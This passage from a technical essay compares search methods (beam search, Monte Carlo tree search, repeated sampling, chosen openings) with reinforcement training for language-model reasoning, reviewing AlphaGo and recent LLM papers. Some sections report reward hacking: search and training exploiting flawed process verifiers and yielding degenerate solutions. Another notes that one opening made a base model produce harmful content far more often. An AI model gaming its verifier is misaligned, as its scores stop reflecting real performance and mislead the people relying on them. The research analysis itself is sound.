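Real steps are harder to judge than this, because a step can be valid without helping to reach the answer. Many process verifiers therefore estimate a partial solution's value, which is the chance that the model will reach a right answer if it continues from there. One way to train such a verifier is to have the model complete each partial solution many times and record how many completions are right. This works poorly for very long solutions. Halfway through the 500 steps, a flawless partial solution has less than a 3 in a million chance of success, so a few dozen completions would almost certainly all fail, just as they would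 after a mistake.

### Beam search

Beam search develops several partial solutions side by side and regularly drops the worst. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, used a version that works as follows with 16 candidates and four continuations each:

1. The model writes 16 possible first steps.
2. The process verifier scores them.
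3. The search keeps the four with the highest scores.
4. The model writes four possible next steps for each, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
5. The search repeats the scoring, pruning and extending until the solutions are complete, or for at most 40 rounds.
6. It adds up the scores of solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

A variant called lookahead search has the model continue each candidate for a few more steps before the verifier scores it. The score then reflects where the candidate leads, but each candidate takes more compute to evaluate.

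Beam search can use the model's own likelihood as the score instead of a verifier. Talwar and colleagues ran such a search, keeping the four most probable of 16 attempts every 64 tokens. With either kind of score, the search permanently discards a partial solution that scores poorly early on, even if it was the only one that could have succeeded.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can return to options it has neglected. It stores the partial solutions as a tree, in which each branch is a possible next step, and explores the tree through repeated simulations. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind that plays the board game Go, used a version with four stages, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*:

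1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search follows the branch with the highest score until it reaches the edge of the explored tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a new position there and asks the model for the probabilities of the next moves.
3. **Evaluation.** It estimates the value of the new position.
4. **Backup.** It adds this estimate to the running average of every branch on the path.

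The score of a branch a is

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average of the estimates made below branch a, P(a) is the model's probability for that branch, N(a) is its number of visits, and ΣN is the number of visits to all the branches at that point. The second term is a bonus, scaled by the constant c, for branches that have high probability under the model but few visits.

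Suppose a problem has two possible first steps, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Let c be 1 and let Q start at zero.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Path explored | Estimated value | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.2 | A: 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A, C | 0.1 | A: 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.57 | B | 0.8 | B: 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.15 | B, D | 0.6 | B: 0.70 |
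| 5 | 0.55 | 0.97 | B, D, E | 0.9 | B: 0.77 |

The scores are tied at first, so the search tries the more probable step, A. Two poor estimates lower A's average while B's bonus grows, so the search switches to B on the third simulation. After five simulations, B has three visits and A has two. AlphaGo plays the most visited move, which here would be B, although the model alone gave A the higher probability. If later estimates below B had been poor, the search would have gone back to A.

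### The precedent of Go and chess

AlphaGo is a useful precedent because it began with an imitative model. Silver and colleagues trained a network on about 30 million positions from the games of strong amateurs, and it predicted the human move 57 percent of the time. They then measured how much search improved its play. In the table, a playout means finishing the game quickly with a simpler move predictor and seeing who wins. The value network is a separate network that estimates the winner directly from the position. In the Elo rating system, a lead of 230 points means winning about 79 percent of games.

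| Version of AlphaGo | How the search evaluates positions | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Move predictor alone | No search | 1517 |
| Move predictor with search | Value network | 2177 |
| Move predictor with search | Playouts | 2416 |
| Move predictor with search | Both | 2890 |
| The same, on many machines | Both | 3140 |

The version with playouts used only human games and the rules of Go, because the simpler predictor had also learned from human moves. It was rated 2416, 899 points higher than the move predictor alone. Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs, was rated 1929.

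The value network did depend on reinforcement training. Silver and colleagues trained a copy of the move predictor through games against earlier versions of itself, then trained the value network to predict the winners of games that this stronger copy played against itself. Adding the value network to the version with playouts gained another 474 points, about a third of the total improvement on one machine. That share depends on the order in which the two are added, since adding the value network first gained 660 points and then adding playouts gained 713.

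Reinforcement training without search improved play much less than search did. The trained copy won just over 80 percent of its games against the original move predictor, a gain of about 240 Elo points. But the training took only a day on 50 graphics processors, while the search used 48 ordinary processors and eight graphics processors for five seconds per move. Later programs such as AlphaZero combined self-play training with search and reached superhuman strength without human games.

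The original move predictor also worked better inside the search than its reinforcement-trained copy, even though the copy played better on its own. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement training favors the single best one. This fits the evidence from repeated sampling that reinforcement training can reduce the variety of a language model's solutions.

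### Search that stays close to human play

AlphaGo's designers turned to self-play partly because a value network trained on human games had memorized their outcomes. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that a value function learned from human games can still be useful. They ran 50 simulations per move in chess and Go, using move predictors and value functions trained only on human games, and measured how often the search chose the move a person had played. Maia1100 and Maia1900 are chess models trained on games by players rated about 1100 and 1900.

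| Model | No search (%) | c = 5 (%) | c = 2 (%) | c = 1 (%) | c = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Maia1900 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go model | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Adding moderate search to the imitative model made it slightly better at predicting human moves. With some of the settings that improved prediction, the model also won more than 90 percent of games against the version without search. Search probably helps prediction because strong players plan ahead, and a network without search imitates this planning imperfectly. The gain in prediction was larger for stronger players, which fits this explanation.

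The constant c determines how closely the search follows human play. If τ is the human-move predictor and π(a) is the share of visits that move a receives, the search approximately maximizes

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(τ ‖ π)

where λ increases with c. This resembles the objective of reinforcement training with a KL penalty, although the two distributions appear in the opposite order. For a fixed c, the penalty weakens as the number of simulations grows. The bonus for a move that keeps the same share of visits shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of simulations, so differences in estimated value increasingly decide the outcome.

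These results are good evidence that some search can make an imitative model both stronger and more human-like. But the strength tests were against the same model without search, not against people. Accuracy also fell below the original level when c was small, so a search that follows its value estimates closely enough stops playing like a person.

### What does not carry over to text

Tree search has three advantages in Go that it lacks in ordinary text. The rules determine which position follows each move and who has won at the end. There are only about 250 legal moves per turn, so the search can list them all. Playouts are also fast, since AlphaGo's simpler predictor chose a move in two microseconds, compared with three milliseconds for the main network.

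A written solution has no fixed list of next steps, so a search can explore only the steps the model generates. Several of these may be the same idea in different words, which spreads visits over duplicate branches. Playing a solution out to the end means generating the rest of the text with a large model, and it may still be unclear whether the final answer is right. Formal proof comes closest to Go because a proof checker can reject illegal steps and detect a finished proof, but the number of possible steps is still enormous and playouts still take a lot of compute.

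### Results with process verifiers

In one of the most informative early tests, Snell and colleagues generated solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark with a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family, prompted with a few worked examples. The generator was therefore close to purely imitative, but they trained its process verifier on whether completions reached the right answer. They had first trained a verifier on steps written by GPT-4 and labelled by people, but even best-of-n easily exploited it, probably because PaLM 2's solutions differ from GPT-4's.

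With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-n. As the budget grew towards 256 samples, the advantage shrank, and beam search often fell behind. Snell and colleagues attribute this to the search exploiting the process verifier. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, while others were only one or two steps long. Beam search gives the verifier's errors more chances to cause this kind of overoptimization because it selects at every step.

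The results depended on difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the model solved them:

| Problems | Beam search with larger budgets |
|---|---|
| Two easiest groups | Accuracy fell |
| Next two groups | Consistently beat best-of-n |
| Hardest group | Hardly any progress with any method |

On easy problems, the model already produces many correct solutions, so stronger selection mostly finds answers that the verifier overrates. On moderately hard problems, the verifier can guide the model towards solutions it would rarely complete by itself. The lack of progress on the hardest problems suggests that the verifier could not guide the model to steps the model almost never wrote.

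Lookahead search generally did worst for the same budget. Snell and colleagues counted a three-step lookahead as four samples, so a budget of 256 allowed only 64 candidates. That could explain much of the deficit, though they interpret it as further evidence of exploitation because lookahead is the most powerful of the three methods.

Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty nearly matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the samples, for example 16 instead of 64. The comparison leaves out the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty. Saving compute in practice would require a way to estimate difficulty with less compute.

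Later studies also found that no one method is always best. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best choice depends on the generator, the process verifier and the difficulty of the problem. With a well-chosen method, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared inference-time methods on eight open models and four reasoning datasets, and found that no method was best on all of them. For each type of model, however, the best method's results kept improving as the compute budget grew.

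When a small model outperforms a larger one by using search, that does not by itself show that search can replace reinforcement training. The verifier adds its own knowledge, and the small model may have learned from a reinforcement-trained one. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.3 percent on AIME 2024 by voting among 64 samples, without tree search. That beats R1's single-sample score of 79.8 percent, but the smaller model had learned to reason by being fine-tuned on R1's output.

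### DeepSeek's failed attempts

DeepSeek tried both process verifiers and Monte Carlo tree search while developing R1, and abandoned them. It gives three reasons for abandoning process verifiers: a single step is hard to define in general reasoning, a step's correctness is hard to judge, and a trained verifier leads to reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the verifier's errors. Retraining the verifier also takes further resources.

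In the tree search experiment, DeepSeek prompted the model to mark the steps of its reasoning and used a trained value model to guide the search for answers. DeepSeek then trained both models on the results and repeated the cycle, hoping that each would improve the other, as in AlphaGo's successors. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek limited how many the search could explore from each point. This sometimes trapped the model in local optima. The value model was also difficult to train, and because it guided every step, its weaknesses made the generated text worse.

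DeepSeek reports that it failed to use tree search to improve a model through repeated training. People sometimes cite this account as evidence that tree search doesn't work for language models, which is a broader claim than DeepSeek makes. DeepSeek says that tree search can improve results at inference when it has a trained value model, and that process verifiers are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search. It also cautions that its failures do not prove the methods unworkable, and it gives no scores for either attempt. The account is better evidence about how hard it is to build a good value function for text than about how well search performs with one.

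### Search inside one chain of thought

A reinforcement-trained reasoning model can search without an outside program by writing an attempt, finding an error, and trying again within the same answer. This is called in-context search. In one example from *DeepSeek-R1*, an intermediate version of R1-Zero squared an equation twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, then stopped and went back to the original. Unlike independent samples, each new attempt can draw on the failed ones.

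DeepSeek compared R1 with GPT-4o on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 solved 61.8 percent with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent with an average of 711. Voting among 16 GPT-4o samples barely helped, even though it used more tokens than R1. On AIME 2024, voting among 64 samples raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent.

These figures show that voting could not close the gap, but they don't show how much of the gap comes from in-context search. The two models differ in many other ways, and voting can fail even when some samples are correct. A fairer test would compare R1-Zero with its base model paired with a good verifier, with both sides using the same number of tokens.

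Getting a model to revise its work without reinforcement training has proved difficult. Snell and colleagues report that asking existing models to correct their reasoning is largely ineffective. They instead fine-tuned a model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Its accuracy rose gradually with each revision, and revising narrowly beat the same number of independent attempts. But about 38 percent of correct answers became wrong at the next revision, because the training examples never showed a correct answer being left alone. Snell and colleagues therefore used voting or a verifier to choose among all the revisions. Revisions alone worked best on easy problems, while hard problems benefited most from a mixture of revisions and independent attempts.

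### When retrying beats independent samples

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) offers a theory of when this kind of retrying is useful. In this theory, the base model writes an attempt of at most n steps, choosing each from at most W options. If the attempt fails, the model reflects on it and flags one step as wrong. Each flag divides that step's relative probability by e^η in later attempts from the same point, where η measures how strongly the model responds to the flag. The model then tries again, either from the beginning or from an earlier point that it hasn't ruled out.

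The result depends on which step the model flags. If the first mistake is in step 3, flagging step 3 rules out every solution that begins that way, while flagging step 40 rules out only a tiny fraction of them. Wolf and colleagues prove that when the model finds the earliest mistake often enough, the number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to

n · W · log(1/γ)

where γ is the lowest probability that the base model gives to continuing correctly from a correct partial solution. With independent samples, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with n.

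The logarithm matters even for a single step. Suppose the model picks the right step 1 percent of the time and the same wrong step 99 percent of the time. Independent sampling takes 100 attempts on average to find the right step. If η is 1, five flags on the wrong step raise the probability of the right one to 60 percent, and seven raise it to 92 percent.

If the model finds only late mistakes, the advantage disappears. Suppose solutions have 40 steps, the model flags no mistake in the first half until it has ruled out every mistake in the second, and every wrong partial solution has at least two possible next steps. The chance of getting the first step right then stays the same for about a million attempts. In general, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the distance between the earliest mistake and the flagged step. Wrongly flagging correct steps does less harm, as long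 as it happens only a limited number of times per step. Encouraging steps that look right can backfire, because a mistaken judgment makes a wrong step more likely.

The theory assumes that the search stops as soon as it produces a correct solution, so the theorem is about coverage, and a verifier is still needed to recognize that solution. The theory also assumes that the model reflects only on failed attempts, but a real model has to notice a failure before it can locate the cause.

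The experiments provide some support. Wolf and colleagues inserted one error into arithmetic and equation-solving exercises and asked a small instruction-tuned Qwen model to find the earliest wrong step. It often found the exact step, though it sometimes picked a later one. This is easier than ordinary self-correction because the model is told that there is an error. The judges that Taşaltı and colleagues audited had no such hint and missed altered numbers.

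In a second experiment, on AIME 2025 problems, Wolf and colleagues cut off a reasoning model's chains of thought about every thousand tokens and measured how often the model solved the problem when it continued from each point. The success rate generally rose along chains that ended in a correct answer and stayed low and erratic along the others. Most self-corrections changed the success rate little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot. In many failed chains, the model kept returning to an approach it had already rejected, which the theory assumes never happens.

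The reasoning model was trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, so these experiments do not show that a purely imitative model can search in this way. In principle it could, since Wolf and colleagues prove that a model which predicts the transcripts of an efficient search accurately enough will search almost as well. Such transcripts are hard to find because people usually publish the solution that worked and leave out the failed attempts.

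## How close search comes to reinforcement training, and at what cost

Whether search matches reinforcement training depends on whether the comparison is of accuracy, efficiency or range. Search matches training in accuracy if it lets the base model answer as many questions correctly as the trained model, however much computing power it uses. It matches in efficiency if it does this with the same computing power per question. It matches in range if, with enough attempts, it can solve every problem the trained model can solve. A base model that needs 100 samples where the trained model needs one could have the same accuracy and range but a hundredth of the efficiency.

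Most comparisons report pass@k, which measures search with a perfect verifier. Search with a real verifier or a vote usually does worse.

### How many base samples replace one trained sample

Sun and colleagues tried to estimate how many samples from a base model are equivalent to a given number from its trained version. They took most of their model pairs from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that applied one reinforcement recipe to several base models. They drew up to 16 samples per problem under 24 sampling settings, which varied features such as the temperature and the threshold for discarding improbable tokens.

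In the first comparison, both models had the same setting and the same number of samples. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, the trained model was ahead under all 24 settings when each model had one, two or four samples. The base model caught up under 2 of them with eight samples and under 13 with 16.

They then let the base model use a different setting and a different number of samples, and fitted the rule

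N_base ≈ α · N_RL^β

Here N_RL is the number of samples from the trained model, and N_base is the number that the base model needs for the same pass@k. The constant α is the exchange rate at one sample, and β determines how the rate changes as the budget grows. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, α is 2.64 and β is 0.6, which gives:

| Samples from the trained model | Samples needed from the base model |
|---|---|
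| 1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 9.2 |
| 16 | 13.9 |

Sun and colleagues round these figures to the nearest budget they tested. Beyond about 11 samples, the base model needs fewer samples than the trained one, which is consistent with the crossovers already seen with repeated sampling. Across seven models, α ranged from 2.3 for Mistral-7B to 7.0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The rule's constants differ on other benchmarks. On GPQA and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, both constants are 1, so the base model needs a better sampling setting but no extra samples. On AIME, β is 0, so the base model gets two samples no matter how many the trained model gets. A fixed number of samples can't be enough in general, because the trained model's pass@k keeps rising with k. Sun and colleagues say the AIME value is only descriptive, and that setting β to 0.6 fits about equally well.

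The next table gives the average error, in percentage points, when predicting the trained Qwen2.5-7B's pass@k from the base model. In the middle column, the prediction is the base model's score with the same setting, so the error roughly measures the gap that search has to close.

| Benchmark | Same setting | Fitted rule |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| AIME | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| GPQA | 8.7 | 6.8 |
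| IFEval | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Average | 8.1 | 3.4 |

The rule accounts for nearly all of the gap on MATH500, where Sun and colleagues developed it, but for less than a quarter of the gap on GPQA. A simpler prediction that they call "base greedy" had an average error of 3.7 points, statistically no different from the rule's. Its error was much larger for some other models, including 15.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

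The rule is also inaccurate in several cases. When Sun and colleagues extended the budgets to 64 samples, and to 256 on AIME, the average error rose to 5.0 points and the AIME error to 12.5, because the rule still gave the base model two samples. When they applied the 7B model's settings and sample numbers unchanged to other models, the error was 10.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 11.0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adjusting α for each model reduced the Llama error to 3.7. On four benchmarks not used in the fitting, the error averaged 5.0 points and reached 13.5 at worst.

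Within these limits, the results are good evidence that a base model with a perfect verifier can match the accuracy of its trained version on standard benchmarks. The base model did less well without a verifier. Sun and colleagues compared majority votes for 23 combinations of model and benchmark, and in 19 the base model's best score was within 5 points of the trained model's. All four exceptions were on MATH500, where the trained models gave the right answer more consistently than the base models did under any setting.

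*What RL Brings to Reasoning* provides an independent check with a different model and larger sampling budgets. It reports pass@k for Qwen3-4B on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Each row of the table pairs a budget for the trained model with the smallest reported budget at which the base model reached the same score.

| Trained samples | Problems solved (%) | Base samples | Problems solved (%) |
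|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 | 4 | 20.8 |
| 4 | 29.6 | 16 | 31.0 |
| 16 | 39.4 | 64 | 43.3 |
| 64 | 51.9 | 128 | 52.5 |
| 256 | 61.4 | 256 | 61.6 |

On hard problems, it takes up to four samples from the base model to match one from the trained model, until budgets become large. The number of base samples needed clearly grows with the budget, which contradicts the AIME version of the fitted rule.

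Counting samples is an imperfect way to compare compute because the trained model writes longer answers. Its AIME responses averaged 6,504 tokens, against 3,248 for the base model, so four base samples use about twice as many tokens as one trained sample. With equal tokens, the base model would get two samples and solve roughly 15 percent of the problems, assuming its score rises by the same amount each time the number of samples doubles. The base model is therefore less efficient than the trained model, even with a perfect verifier that uses no compute.

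Voting falls further short of reinforcement training. Across the four years of AIME problems, voting among 16 samples from the base model gave the right answer 16.7 percent of the time, while a single sample from the trained model was right 19.3 percent of the time and used an eighth as many tokens.

### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* also tests where in an answer the trained model's advantage arises. At each position, it compares the most probable next token from the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B, given the same unfinished answer. If the two tokens match, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, as they did at about 4 percent of positions, the answer continues with the trained model's token.

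| How the base model's answer is changed | AIME pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| No change | 10.0 |
| First word is "Alright" | 13.2 |
| First word is "Alright", then the base model's top token wherever the models differ | 14.7 |
| Trained model's token wherever the models differ | 18.4 |
| Trained model writes everything | 19.3 |

Borrowing these tokens recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 77 to 109 percent. The trained model usually begins with "Alright", and borrowing that word alone recovered 35 percent of the gain. The later borrowed tokens added 5.2 points, or 56 percent of the gain. On MATH-500, borrowing recovered the whole gain for Qwen3-4B and more than 85 percent for two other model pairs.

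The results support the view that a base model can carry out most of a solution if something steers it at the right moments. The method is still not a substitute for training, because it runs the trained model at every step.

A small classifier could use the base model's confidence alone to find the positions where the two models' predictions diverge most. But restricting power sampling to those positions left AIME accuracy at 9.8 percent, no better than ordinary sampling, so the harder part is choosing the right token there.

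Simple rules did not help either. The trained model writes "Wait" almost six times per answer and the base model rarely does, so in one test the experimenters forced the base model to write it after certain section breaks. Accuracy fell from 10.0 to 4.5 percent. Forcing "Wait" after an "Alright" opening reduced accuracy to 0.3 percent. In the 38 successful answers analysed, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2 percent were words such as "Wait" and "Alright".

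Four percent of a long answer is also many choices, about 250 borrowed tokens in each of those 38 answers. Most may have made no difference, but if only 20 mattered and each had two plausible options, there would be about a million combinations. A search would need a verifier that could judge the choices as the model made them, but process verifiers for ordinary text are unreliable.

Borrowing also solved more of the AIME problems. With 256 samples per problem, it solved 67.5 percent, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model and 61.6 percent for the base model. Only the lead over the trained model is statistically significant. The trained model's choices can evidently be useful without the loss of variety that usually comes with training.

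### Machine reasoning inside base models

A single word can recover a third of the gain from reinforcement training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) traces this effect to the base models' training data. The findings complicate any claim that such models only imitate people.

They looked for short openings that improve a base model's reasoning, using this procedure:

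1. Find the 20 two-token openings that the model is most likely to produce, averaged over 30 mathematics problems.
2. Sample 16 answers to each problem with each opening.
3. Discard openings that often lead to no final answer.
4. Choose the opening whose answers agree with one another most.

The procedure requires no correct answers and does not change the model's weights. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the procedure chose a period, two line breaks, and "Okay". Starting every answer this way raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for the reinforcement-trained version. For Qwen3-14B, the procedure chose "Alright" and a comma, which raised the score from 72 to 87 percent, about the same as its reinforcement-trained version.

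Reinforcement training made the same openings more common. When Wang and colleagues trained the two models themselves, the probability of the chosen opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. Given the same preceding text, the base and trained models' predictions differed most on the first two tokens and were similar after that.

The openings work because of associations in the training data. Olmo's mid-training, a late stage of ordinary text prediction on selected material, included synthetic (machine-written) reasoning examples, 83 percent of which open with "Okay". To test whether such associations cause the effect, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the mid-training data and repeated the stage on 10 billion tokens. When answers started with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2 percent on MATH-500, while a model trained on the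 unedited data scored 2.4 percent.

Olmo is thus one base model that has picked up machine-written reasoning from its training data. When search or a well-chosen opening brings such a model close to its further-trained version, some of the improvement may come from the training, possibly reinforcement training, of the models that wrote that reasoning.

Such text weakens the first premise of the safety argument for imitation, because the model no longer writes only what people would write. Wang and colleagues also tested different openings on unsafe requests. The Olmo base model produced harmful content 0.2 percent of the time with the reasoning opening and 42.4 percent of the time with "Okay" followed by a comma. Its behaviour therefore depended heavily on which part of its training data the opening led it to imitate.

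Machine-written reasoning may not explain everything. The "Okay" opening improved Olmo's accuracy before mid-training, and it kept working after the edit removed the word from the mid-training data. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, possibly because its training data contained less text of this kind. A clean test would compare search and reinforcement training on a base model trained only on human writing, but the strongest results come from Qwen and Olmo models.

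The results of the two studies also differ in how much of the gap an opening can close. Wang and colleagues closed all of it, including on AIME 2024, whereas "Alright" closed only 35 percent for Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues used larger models, searched for the best opening and allowed answers of up to 31,744 tokens, compared with 8,192 in the other study. Any of these could explain the difference.

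### Problems that only the trained model solves

On easy problems, what a base model can solve with repeated sampling is hard to distinguish from what its trained version can solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered correctly after reinforcement training but not before, when it always chose the most probable token. With 64 samples, the base model solved all 29. Most of the gain from short training came from better formatting, but longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

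The results are very different for unfamiliar tasks. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used 80 new problems at five levels of difficulty. The pretrained model almost never produced a complete solution to the hardest problems, even with 1,024 samples, while the reinforcement-trained model solved them reliably with 16. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports an even larger change on Manufactoria-HAS, a family of puzzles. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles with 128 samples each, but it solved all of them after reinforcement training in stages.

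Prolonged training seems to have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement training for much longer than usual in a project called ProRL. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL as evidence that such training can teach a model to solve tasks the base model fails even when sampled many times, but acknowledge that their own results do not cover training of that length. According to *RL Grokking Recipe*, ProRL's clearest gains were on puzzles about letters arranged in two dimensions, where the base model did poorly.

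*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement training raised pass@128 only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of the model's competence, neither too easy nor too hard. Pretraining heavily covers the kinds of tasks in standard mathematics and programming benchmarks, so reinforcement training adds little to the range of problems a model can solve there given many attempts.

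Training can go beyond the base model because it changes the model that generates later attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of eight attempts then contains a correct answer less than 1 percent of the time, so the model learns almost nothing from that problem directly. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on the hard one to 2 percent, about 15 percent of groups contain a correct answer, and further training can raise the rate again. Repeated sampling from an unchanged model leaves the success rate per attempt at 1 in 1,000.

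Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to widen the range on standard benchmarks by choosing the training problems carefully. They ran three rounds of the following steps on each of five models:

1. Draw 256 samples per training problem to find out which problems the model can barely solve or can't solve.
2. Fine-tune the model on between 20 and 43 worked solutions to such problems, written by a teacher model.
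3. Run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

The curriculum raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed to solve 538 problems in 256 samples, counting each problem once per model. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 that they had solved before.

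Those figures probably overstate what rewards can do. The worked solutions added knowledge from another model, so reward alone does not account for the gain. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 23.3 percent of AIME 2024 problems and 12.2 percent of AIME 2025 problems within 256 samples, whereas *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports 68.3 percent for the base version of that model over four years of AIME problems. If the test cut answers short or failed to parse them, some of the problems that seem newly solvable may reflect only that the model learned to finish an answer in the right format. Ordinary GRPO also raised the two Qwen3-8B scores by 13 and 24 points, which a change in format explains more easily than new mathematical ability does.

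*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* provides cleaner evidence on mathematics. Restricting updates to the hardest group of training problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training without a teacher could therefore widen the range of problems the model solved, but ordinary training had hidden this gain because the model lost the ability to solve other problems.

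Together, these results make it implausible that base models can generally solve the same range of problems as reinforcement-trained models, though this is roughly true for well-practised kinds of problem. All the results rely on repeated sampling from the base model. If the model fails a problem 1,024 times in a row, its success rate on that problem is most likely below 0.3 percent per sample, but this is little evidence of what a tree search with a good process verifier could do.

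### When training pays for itself

Training costs a lot once, while search costs extra on every question. If training costs T, search costs s per question, and the trained model costs r per question, then the total costs are equal after

Q = T / (s − r)

questions. Training is cheaper beyond that number, and search is cheaper below it.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* gives enough detail to estimate roughly how much computation reinforcement training took. Its Qwen3-4B run had 460 steps, each with 128 problems and eight attempts per problem, for 471,040 attempts in all. By the end, the median attempt was 3,917 tokens long. If attempts averaged that length throughout the run, the model generated about 1.85 billion tokens. Learning from a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so generation and learning together took about as much arithmetic as generating 7.4 billion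 tokens.

On AIME, four base samples did slightly better than one trained sample. They used 12,992 tokens against 6,504, a difference of 6,488 per question. Dividing 7.4 billion by 6,488 gives a break-even point of about 1.1 million questions. The number falls quickly when search needs more samples to equal one trained answer:

| Base samples per question | Extra tokens per question | Break-even number of questions |
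|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,488 | 1.1 million |
| 16 | 45,464 | 160,000 |
| 256 | 825,000 | 8,900 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 million | 2,300 |

A research group with a few thousand moderately hard problems would therefore save computing power by searching, but a company that answers millions of questions a day would do better to train, and might recover the computing power used for training within the first day.

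The estimate could be off by several times in either direction. It assumes a perfect verifier that uses no compute. Using a large model as the verifier would increase the compute needed for search and lower the break-even point. If voting is the only way to choose an answer, there may be no break-even point, since a vote among 16 answers did not reach the trained model's accuracy. The estimate also leaves out failed training runs, experiments with settings, and collecting thousands of problems with known answers. Including these would favour search. Arithmetic is also an imperfect measure, because generating text one token at a time uses processors less efficiently than training does. Counting only the generated tokens would lower the first figure in the table to about 280,000 questions.

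Search methods differ greatly in how much compute they need. The faster power sampler by Ji and colleagues takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary decoding and requires no verifier. Where it works, a model might have to answer millions of questions before training would save compute overall. Tree search and resampling can be far slower. On the 500 problems of MATH500, Sun and colleagues' runs of these methods took an average of 56 GPU-hours each, compared with 0.2 GPU-hours for drawing 16 ordinary samples per problem. That is nearly 300 times as much, but the recorded number of tokens rose by only about 60 percent, so much of the difference may come from inefficient software.

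Finding a good opening avoids the usual trade-off because the search happens only once per model. Wang and colleagues' procedure samples 9,600 answers, about 2 percent of the number of attempts in the Qwen3-4B training run. After that, the model generates only one answer per question, though a longer one. Olmo's average length rose from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens. When an opening works as well as it did for Olmo, this method takes much less compute than either repeated sampling or training. But it can only bring out reasoning that the model already produces readily after the right few words.

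### Small models and short problems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, tested on mathematics or programming problems with one checkable answer. The reinforcement runs were also small. The Qwen3-4B run used eight GPUs, and Sun and colleagues did not test prolonged training. If longer training widens the range of problems a model can solve, as the work on unfamiliar puzzles suggests, comparisons with short runs make search look better than it would against a company's best model.

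The largest gap in the evidence is on long agentic tasks. Four of the most detailed comparisons (Sun and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning*) include no such tasks. Hwang and colleagues did beat GRPO with search on agent benchmarks, but their search used a value network trained on rewards.

Agentic tasks are probably harder for search. Complete successes become too rare for repeated sampling to find, as they do with long written solutions. Many tasks also have no easy way to check whether an action was good. Search also requires that the model can try again from the same starting point. This is possible with a mathematics problem, or with software in a resettable test environment, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent or money it has spent. To search over such actions, it would need a simulation accurate enough to predict their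 results.

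## How much optimization pressure selection applies

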